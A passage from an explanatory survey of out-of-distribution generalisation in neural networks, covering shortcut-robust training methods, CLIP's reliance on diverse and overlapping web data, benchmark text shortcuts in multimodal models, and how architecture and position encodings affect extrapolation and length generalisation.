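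The two cues differ in how steady they are. As evidence for a label, colour is worth ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 units of log-odds in the first environment and ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 in the second. Shape is worth ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 in both. The practical version of IRM therefore minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where R_e is the loss in environment e, f is the network's output and λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero when scaling the output up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. A network that uses only colour can't achieve this in both environments, but one that uses only shape can.

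Invariant risk minimization has proved fragile. According to *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a related technique, the settings for the original experiment came from a random search over 50 trials and included a λ of about 91,257. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version failed on a variant in which colour was the stable cue and shape the unstable one. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the original code did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits. A network that saw only grey images did perfectly, but removing the colour requires already knowing that colour is the shortcut.

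*Group-robust training* also requires the shortcut to be identified. Its usual test is Waterbirds, in which Sagawa and colleagues pasted pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds, so that bird and background matched in 95% of training images. The combinations of bird and background form four groups. Their method, GroupDRO, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group by giving more weight to groups with a high loss during training. In the cow example, a network that uses only the background gets every matching image right and every mismatched one wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A network that uses the outline gets 90% in every group, so it does better under the new objective. However, GroupDRO requires a background label for each training image. It also requires some limit on memorisation, because a network that memorises its training set has almost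 no loss in any group, which leaves nothing to reweight.

*Last-layer retraining* takes less computation. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer weights these numbers to produce an answer. The method keeps the earlier layers fixed and refits only the last one on a small set of images in which bird and background are unrelated. This works if the earlier layers represent the bird but the last layer gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that this was often the case, and that the method could match more elaborate ones on standard shortcut tests. It can't help if the earlier layers have discarded the information about the bird. The digit-and-photograph experiments don't show whether the networks discarded the neglected cue or gave it too little weight, because they examined only the networks' outputs.

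### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed (2020) to compare, under the same conditions, methods for training networks to work in unfamiliar domains. With careful implementation and tuning, ordinary training did at least as well overall as the methods designed for this purpose. Tuning is difficult because the best settings depend on the new domain, and the developer is supposed to have no data from it.

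In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, training over 100,000 models. In most pairs they created the shifts themselves, alone or in combination. They made a cue such as colour predict the label in all but 1% of training images, made some kinds of image rare, or left some kinds out. Three further pairs came from the wildlife, satellite and tumour collections in WILDS. The table gives average accuracy for four of the methods, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. AutoAugment alters the training images in automatically chosen ways, such as rotating them or changing their colours.

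| Method | Created shifts, from scratch | Created shifts, pretrained | WILDS, from scratch | WILDS, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| GroupDRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |

IRM did worse than ordinary training in every column. GroupDRO made little difference on the created shifts, though it aims to improve accuracy on the worst group, which an average partly hides. Altering the training images helped more, except for networks trained from scratch on the WILDS data. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but adding another shift to a shortcut, the most damaging of the three kinds of shift, barely lowered accuracy further.

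### Answering image questions without the image

Multimodal models, which take both text and images, may use a newer kind of shortcut by working out the answer from the wording of the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. On a separate set of 200 questions about missing images, the models in the study confidently described the images anyway over 60% of the time on average.

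Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions from that benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. As in the cow example, the held-out questions shared a cue with the training questions, in this case habits of wording. The radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 such questions.

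The figure of 70% to 80% overstates how much the text reveals, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 51 points with images and 22.9 without, so the model kept 45% of its accuracy above chance, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

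To clean the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of the questions. On the rest, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. But this procedure also removes questions that the models answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate 58% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. The 15.4% on MicroVQA is also below the 20% expected from random guessing among its five options, so the remaining questions probably include some whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The cleaned scores therefore aren't a fair measure of how well the models interpret images.

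Asadi and colleagues found that the models were more accurate when they had the images, and they don't claim that the models never use them. The experiments show that many questions can be answered from the text alone, and that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of visual understanding. They don't show how often a model ignores a picture it has been given. Researchers could measure this by keeping a question's wording and swapping the picture for one that changes the right answer, much as the cat with elephant skin was used to test whether networks rely on shape or texture.

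## Does broader training data solve the problem?

Training favours a shortcut only as long as it works in the training data, so one remedy is to collect data varied enough that the shortcut often fails. The web has pictures of almost everything in almost every style, and much of what researchers know about learning from web images comes from OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text, compared with 1.28 million labelled photographs in the standard ImageNet training set. They searched for pairs whose text matched one of 500,000 queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects wouldn't dominate the dataset.

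### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training compares every image in a batch with every text in it, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and text j, the loss for image i is

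−ln( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ) ),

where τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. A matching loss runs in the other direction, from each text to all the images. Lowering the two losses makes each image more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, of which there were 32,767.

To classify photographs, a user writes a short text naming each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the text most similar to the image. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the text for "dog" and 0.20 with the text for "cat". With τ = 0.07, its value at the start of training, the formula gives "dog" a probability of about 81%. To change the classes, the user only has to change the texts. This method is called *zero-shot* classification. With it, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without training on any of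 ImageNet's 1.28 million examples.

CLIP's OOD scores attracted even more attention. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy drops by about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, half the usual drop and an improvement that no earlier training method had achieved. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists scores of 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2 for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. Given that ImageNet score, the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet networks predicts about 50% on ImageNet-V2, so the model's effective robustness (accuracy above the line) is 5 to 6 points.

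In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard networks on natural shifts, but generally no advantage on the benchmark's other tests. Contamination is also a concern, because test sets that are OOD for a network trained on ImageNet may not be OOD for one trained on much of the web. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private, so outsiders couldn't check its analysis of how much the data overlapped with the test sets. Later researchers therefore mostly trained their own CLIP models on public data, especially LAION-400M, which has about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

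### Captions or images?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, the source of that data, training on captions, using text to name the classes afterwards, and the loss function. The amount of data was already an unlikely cause, since more data doesn't move networks off the line relating accuracy on standard test data to accuracy on shifted data.

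To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained networks on these photographs with either the captions, as in CLIP, or class labels. The networks trained on captions followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models. The best scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNet-V2, where the probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts about 22%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports no effective robustness for CLIP models trained on these captions.

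Fang and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, with 15 million captioned images from Flickr. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with class labels obtained by searching the captions for class names. Although this procedure used no language model, the network was about as accurate as CLIP trained on the same images. They conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more diverse, and that captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on images that nobody has labelled.

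The caption experiment is a clean comparison, but its networks are weak. They classify under a third of ImageNet correctly, so the result doesn't rule out that captions matter more at a larger scale. "More diverse images" is also a vague explanation. A wide range of photographs might teach a network to recognise objects in any style, or the web data might already include the sketches and paintings that make up the test sets.

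### Removing the near-copies

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. Their CLIP model correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings with a near-duplicate in the training data, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart. This gap alone doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because a typical drawing of a common object is probably both easier to recognise and more likely to have lookalikes.

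They then removed the training images most similar to the test drawings and trained again. They started with 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and left a training set no more similar to any test drawing than ImageNet is.

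Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings. On ImageNet-R, a set of art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Near-copies of test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, the deletion rule removed only images that closely resembled particular test images. It could remove a drawing of a dog that resembled a test drawing and leave millions of other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that CLIP may have recognised drawings of dogs by combining what it learned from drawings of cats and photographs of dogs. They considered removing all the sketches, but thought it too unclear what should count as one, for example a tattoo or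 a small sketch printed on a mug.

### Removing the whole domain

A year later, much the same group found a way to do it in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies of test images, from *domain contamination*, where they contain other images of the same kind. They divided images by texture. "Natural" images are photographs or realistic renderings with fine texture, and "renditions" are sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with flat or simplified texture. They labelled tattoos, collages and images that were mostly text "ambiguous".

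One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images. The researchers used 13,000 of them to train domain classifiers built on a pretrained CLIP, and split the rest equally into a validation set for choosing thresholds and a test set. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a domain belonged there. At these thresholds, the natural-image classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and the rendition classifier accepted 35% of the renditions. From 200 million images, the researchers obtained 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They also applied the classifiers to the cleaned training data from the 2023 experiment and found that it still contained at least 11 million renditions.

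The test sets needed cleaning as well. In a sample of 1,000 "paintings" from DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, 101 were natural images. The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of about 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
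| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most test sets of renditions, CLIP trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as CLIP trained on an equally large random sample that included renditions. This held for datasets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs didn't close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, but they had no larger dataset without renditions to test this on.

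The comparison with the random sample isn't perfectly controlled, because that sample also contains many ambiguous images and nobody matched the objects shown in each dataset. The mixed datasets provide stronger evidence. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. LAION-Natural probably still contained some renditions. At 98% precision, about a million of its 57 million images would not be natural images, so even 17.8% may overstate how well CLIP does when trained without renditions.

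On unfamiliar photographs, however, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. This held for ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them). The variety of web photographs seems to be enough for these tests, although it is hard to know how many of the unusual angles and backgrounds were already in the training data.

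The group also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images in the training data. The paper's text puts the best ratio between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so only an equal mixture fits both. In another experiment, the group kept the natural images fixed and gradually added renditions. With more natural images, CLIP needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Natural images therefore help a network recognise renditions, though adding a few renditions helps much more.

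### Is "illusion" a fair word?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is a fair criticism of how people had interpreted the benchmarks. CLIP scored highly on ImageNet-Sketch mostly because it had trained on sketches, but people had taken the score as evidence that it could handle a style it hadn't trained on. Anyone who used the score to predict performance on images that are rare on the web, such as scans from a new medical instrument, would probably have been too optimistic.

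It doesn't matter to someone who needs software that recognises sketches whether it works because of a better learning rule or a better dataset. Adding a domain to the training data solves the problem for that domain, often with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. In the mixed datasets, for example, adding renditions barely reduced accuracy on photographs. But this has to be repeated for each new domain, and someone has to know about the domain and find data from it.

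The natural-only model also did much better than chance on renditions, averaging 17.8% over test sets with hundreds of classes each. It therefore generalised somewhat across styles, though much less than CLIP's original scores suggested.

### How often a concept appears

Even when a model's training data covers a domain, it may not cover the object in a particular picture. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied how CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on the number of training images that show it. The study covered 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks, including objects, scenes and activities. It counted an image-caption pair towards a concept only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging network detected it in the picture. Both checks were needed because captions are unreliable. In one dataset, 36% of captions had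 no concept in common with their image.

For ten CLIP models trained on four datasets, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of images. If n(c) is the number of training images that show concept c, then

accuracy(c) ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n(c),

where a and b depend on the model and the task. To take invented numbers, suppose accuracy is 30% for concepts with 1,000 images and b is 10 points. Concepts with 10,000 images then reach 40%, and those with 100,000 reach 50%. The first gain of ten points corresponds to 9,000 more images and the second to 90,000. An accuracy of 80% would correspond to 100 million images of a single concept, a quarter of LAION-400M. (The formula can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, and some of the measured curves dipped slightly for the most common concepts.)

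Udandarao and colleagues still found the trend after removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, although accuracy fell. They also found it in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts. The trend held for 24 image generators too, when performance was measured by ratings of how good the pictures looked instead of accuracy.

They conclude that models need exponentially more data on a concept for each further step in accuracy. The formula makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the curves compare different concepts, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A worm snake is rarer in the data than a dog, but it also looks a lot like other small snakes. Measuring the effect of extra worm snake images would require adding them and training again, which neither check did.

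The web has very few images of most concepts. In each of the datasets, over two thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collection. The same concepts tended to be rare in all of them, so a larger collection from the same source has similar gaps. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set, called Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for larger models, which suggests that scale helps even with rare concepts.

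Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that a class's frequency correlates less with its accuracy in CLIP models than in networks trained on class labels. They attribute part of this to CLIP comparing each image only with the texts in its batch, whereas an ordinary ImageNet classifier compares each image with all 1,000 classes, including the most common ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier with a random selection of classes at each step, its predictions became less biased towards common classes. More descriptive captions also weakened the link between frequency and accuracy. These findings are compatible with Fang and colleagues' result, because uneven class frequencies and a change in image style are different problems.

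### More examples or more variety?

The image studies suggest that the amount of data matters less than what is in it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP trained on 100 million LAION images, chosen for their similarity to six test sets, did about as well on those tests as CLIP trained on 200 million. This mainly shows that the remaining images were irrelevant to the tests. A smaller dataset might not do as well on other tasks.

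Researchers can separate quantity from variety more cleanly with artificial data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to pick up a rule from one example in the prompt. The prompts consisted of arbitrary tokens, replaced here with ordinary words. After "pear lamp lamp, coat fish" the right continuation is "fish", because the example follows the pattern ABB. After "pear lamp pear, coat fish" it is "coat", because the pattern is ABA.

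A transformer can do well on this task without representing the pattern generally. To test whether it has a general representation, Li and Webb averaged its internal activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, and again over many ABB prompts. They then gave it a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its activity and added the ABB average. If the transformer represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch to the one that ABB requires. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the answer switches in this way.

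With 2 million training prompts, the flip rate was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100 words and close to 100% for 500 or more. Each model was measured when it first reached 95% accuracy on held-out prompts, so the models had nearly equal accuracy but solved the task differently. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 100,000 prompts were enough to produce a flip rate of 100%, and with it the general representation that 2 million prompts with 50 words had not produced. More varied rules also helped. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

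The number of prompts still mattered. With 200 prompts, the flip rate was near zero even with 10,000 words, and the models also failed on held-out prompts. Variety wasn't strictly necessary, because the flip rate eventually rose sharply when Li and Webb kept training the 50-word and 100-word models long after those models had mastered the task.

One experiment tested out-of-distribution behaviour by building a shortcut into the training data. Half the words appeared only in the A position and half only in the B position, so a model could identify the pattern from the third word of the example without comparing it with the first two. The test then swapped the positions of the two groups. Models with a vocabulary of 100 did very well on held-out prompts with the original arrangement but failed after the swap. Models with larger vocabularies got the swapped prompts right, although the shortcut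 was just as reliable in their training data.

A likely reason is that a larger vocabulary makes the shortcut harder to learn. A model that relies on the shortcut has to store the position of every word, which means 100 facts for the smaller vocabulary and 10,000 for the larger one, whereas comparing the words takes the same rule for any vocabulary. The bias towards easy cues would then favour the general rule.

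The larger vocabulary changed what the model learned, which helped it on prompts that remained outside the training distribution, whereas renditions helped CLIP by making the test images familiar. Li and Webb found a similar effect of vocabulary on a second task, in which a model had to remember which attribute belonged to which name. But each model was small and trained on a single artificial task. The models reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier work had found in large language models, and it is unknown how far the effect carries over to training on mixed web text.

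## How much does the architecture matter?

A network's *architecture* is the arrangement of its units and connections, which engineers choose before training. The architecture and the data together determine which rule the network learns, and for simple networks the architecture's effect outside the training data is easy to calculate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks of ReLU units in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input grows, each unit in the first layer either stays at zero or changes at a constant rate, so the graph of the network's output consists of straight pieces.

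Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1. In that range, its graph can follow the curve closely with many short straight pieces. Beyond x = 1 there are no examples to make the graph bend, so it continues in a nearly straight line. If that line has a slope of 2, as x² does at x = 1, the network gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. At x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100.

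Every ReLU network becomes linear eventually, because it has a finite number of pieces. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions there, R² was always above 0.99. They also proved, for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, that the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. (This is compatible with the drift towards constant predictions in high dimensions, since a constant is a line with slope zero.)

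A network of this kind should do well if the true function is linear, but only if the training data cover every direction. If all the examples of y = x have positive x, then x and max(0, x) both fit them perfectly, but at x = −5 they give −5 and 0. In the experiments, errors were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs had only one sign. Xu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts cause a similar problem because the data lack some combinations of features, as when camels appear only in deserts.

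### Matching the network to the algorithm

Engineers can also build the nonlinear steps of a task into the network, so that training only has to supply the linear ones. Xu and colleagues call this *linear algorithmic alignment*. Their main example uses a graph neural network, in which each node of a graph, such as a town on a road map, repeatedly updates its own numbers using those of its neighbours. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest routes in a similar way:

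d_k(u) = min_v [ d_(k−1)(v) + w(v, u) ].

Here d_k(u) is the shortest distance from the start to town u using at most k roads, and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. If u's two neighbours are 3 and 5 km from the start, and their roads to u are 4 and 1 km long, the shortest distance to u is min(3 + 4, 5 + 1) = 6 km.

A graph network with a built-in minimum over neighbours only has to learn the addition, which is linear and so also works for longer roads. Most graph networks add up their neighbours' contributions instead, so the trained part would have to approximate the minimum, which is nonlinear. The networks with a built-in minimum did much better on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths. The gap was smaller on graphs like the training ones, so an ordinary held-out test could easily miss it.

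Changing the input can have the same effect. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how objects move under gravity, its predictions for new masses and distances were better if they supplied the main term of Newton's law for each pair of objects. The network already had the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it left only linear steps to learn. Both solutions require someone to know much of the algorithm beforehand. The general claim is still a hypothesis, which Xu and colleagues proved only for a simple graph problem.

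### Memory and longer strings

The amount and kind of memory in a network also limit which algorithms it can carry out. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), using 20,910 models and 15 tasks on strings of symbols. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Checking whether a string has an even number of 1s (*parity*) only requires remembering "even" or "odd". Reversing a string requires a stack, where only the top item is accessible. Duplicating a string requires a tape on which the machine can move back and forth.

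An ordinary recurrent network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers forward as its memory. An LSTM is an RNN with a more elaborate memory that can count. Delétang and colleagues added a stack or a tape to other RNNs, and tested transformers with five ways of representing position. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that each architecture got right in the best of ten runs.

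| Task | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 | 50 |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 | 50 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 50 |
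| Sorting | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 20 |

With 90% accuracy as the threshold for success, the RNN with a tape solved 11 of the 15 tasks, the RNN with a stack 7, the LSTM 5, the plain RNN 4 and the transformer 2. The architectures that failed still failed with more training data and time, even where they fitted the training data perfectly. The recurrent networks' results mostly followed the Chomsky hierarchy, but the transformer's did not, because it could sort but failed at parity, which the hierarchy ranks as much easier.

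This is strong evidence that the form of a network's memory matters, but weaker evidence about what transformers can do in general. The transformers in the table produced the whole output in one pass, without writing intermediate steps. As Delétang and colleagues point out, a failure shows only that the training didn't find suitable weights. They suspect the way the transformers represented position caused the failures. Activity in the first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

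### Why longer sums are hard

A model shows *length generalisation* when it correctly handles inputs or produces solutions longer than any in its training data. Transformers need information about the order of their tokens, and most get it from a *position encoding*. A learned absolute encoding adds a separate list of trained numbers to the token at each position. If no training input has more than 16 tokens, training never sets the numbers for position 17.

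*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares position encodings in a small transformer that had to copy, at every position, the token three places earlier. After training on sequences of up to 16 tokens, the version with a learned absolute encoding was 37% accurate on sequences of 48. It was still right at the first 16 positions, a third of the total, but no better than chance at the rest. A version with *rotary encoding*, which makes comparisons between tokens depend on how far apart they are, remained 100% accurate.

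Addition is harder because the distance between matching digits grows with the length of the numbers. With a plus sign between two n-digit numbers, matching digits are n + 1 tokens apart. That is 21 tokens for 20-digit numbers and 101 for 100-digit numbers, so training on 20-digit numbers never requires a model to attend that far back.

Rotary encoding did poorly in a broader comparison, *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023). The transformers were trained from scratch on ten tasks, mostly with lengths up to 20, and tested on lengths up to 40. Rotary encoding was only slightly better than absolute encoding, and using no positional encoding gave the best overall results. These models can work out position without an encoding because each token can see only itself and earlier tokens. If a token spreads its attention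 evenly over the t tokens so far, the marker at the start gets a share of 1/t, which reveals the token's position.

However, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that a suitable position encoding was better than none for long addition. Some of their models, trained on sums of up to 10 digits, often added digits adjacent to the correct ones when given 11 digits. In the longer sums, mistakes were about equally common with and without a carry, so the models seem to have had more trouble finding the right digits than adding them.

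The researchers wrote the numbers in reverse, so that the model could work out each carry before it needed it, and labelled digits of the same place value with the same letter. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 before reversal. They also drew the position numbers at random from a wide range during training. Their best model, which used a flexible position encoding called FIRE and trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. But when they trained ten models with different starting weights, all ten did perfectly on sums of familiar length while their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, which is another case of underspecification.

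*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for the letters. Its *Abacus* encoding restarts the count at each number, so all the units digits share one position, all the tens digits share the next, and so on. During training, the count starts at a random value from 1 to 100, so the model practises with positions up to about 120 even though the numbers have at most 20 digits. Models trained this way reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums, and some could handle 120 digits.

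Abacus works partly by making the test more like the training data. The sums are longer than any in training, but training has already covered their position values, and McLeish and colleagues accept that the model can't go beyond those. The encoding also marks which digits belong in the same column, much as the built-in minimum performed part of the computation in the route-finding network. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) also aims to make test positions familiar, using random continuous values as positions, and reports better length generalisation with a method that isn't limited to numbers.

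### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a rule for predicting when length generalisation succeeds. It relies on RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers do easily. A program in RASP-L can't contain loops. It can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with them, such as finding the middle of the input. According to the *RASP-L conjecture*, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if

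- one transformer can represent the solution for every length
- the solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L
- the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere.

Copying illustrates the difference between easy and hard tasks. To copy "a c d b", a model can find the letter it has just written in the original and write the one that follows. This works at any length as long as no letter occurs twice. With "a b a b a" the rule is ambiguous, so the model has to keep track of its exact position. In the experiments, transformers generalised to longer inputs when copying without repeats, counting, sorting and finding the most frequent symbol. They failed to do so on copying with repeats, parity and addition.

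The conjecture also predicts which changes should help. Addition is easy to write in RASP-L when the digits are labelled and in reverse order, and most models trained on more than 40 digits in this format solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. With the answer in the usual order, models failed on those sums, because the first digit can depend on every carry that follows. Models trained on a balanced mixture of short and long carry chains succeeded even in this harder format.

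A *scratchpad*, another name for a chain of thought, can help by replacing a loop with a series of single steps. For parity, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had the model write a symbol for "odd" or "even" after each 1 it found. Most models trained on strings longer than 35 then solved strings of 50. But a scratchpad made it harder to find the most frequent symbol, because the intermediate steps were more complicated than the original task. Kazemnejad and colleagues used other scratchpad formats and found that they helped only with addition.

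Large pretrained models can also struggle with problems longer than those they were trained on. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) found that models with up to about 100 billion weights still failed on longer problems after fine-tuning, even with scratchpads. Showing a pretrained model a few worked scratchpads in its prompt was much more effective. Architectures other than transformers can have the same problem. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models with the recurrent Mamba architecture learned five-digit addition perfectly but generalised little or not at all to longer numbers, even when they only had to copy the two numbers into a calculator command.

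Part of the conjecture is now a theorem. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, analyse an idealised learner. For each n, it chooses the simplest transformer that is right on all inputs up to length n/2, using a measure of simplicity that discourages accidental attention between distant positions. If the task has a solution that uses positions only in certain local or repeating ways, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is also right on inputs up to length n. Ordinary training doesn't choose transformers this way, and the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be.

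Later work has mostly used C-RASP, a formal relative of RASP-L. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general method can compute how long the training inputs must be, although a bound exists for a restricted class. Researchers have had more success predicting whether a transformer will generalise on a given task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a fast procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a task from the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy. In its experiments, transformers handled strings much longer than those in training when C-RASP could express the task, but their accuracy on other tasks collapsed soon after the training length. Whether C-RASP can express a task therefore predicts length generalisation better than the task's place in the Chomsky hierarchy does, at least for small models trained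 on one task.

### Convolution and attention

For natural images, the effect of architecture is harder to isolate. A convolutional network applies small filters to an image, while a *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. Early comparisons of the two often changed several things at once. *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (2023) gives the example of comparing a convolutional network with 25 million weights to a transformer with 86 million.

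*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a transformer of similar size, using the same data and training procedure. The transformer's apparent advantage on images altered to cause mistakes disappeared once the convolutional network used the transformer's training methods. The transformer still did better on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and repainted ImageNet images, which the researchers attributed to its attention layers.

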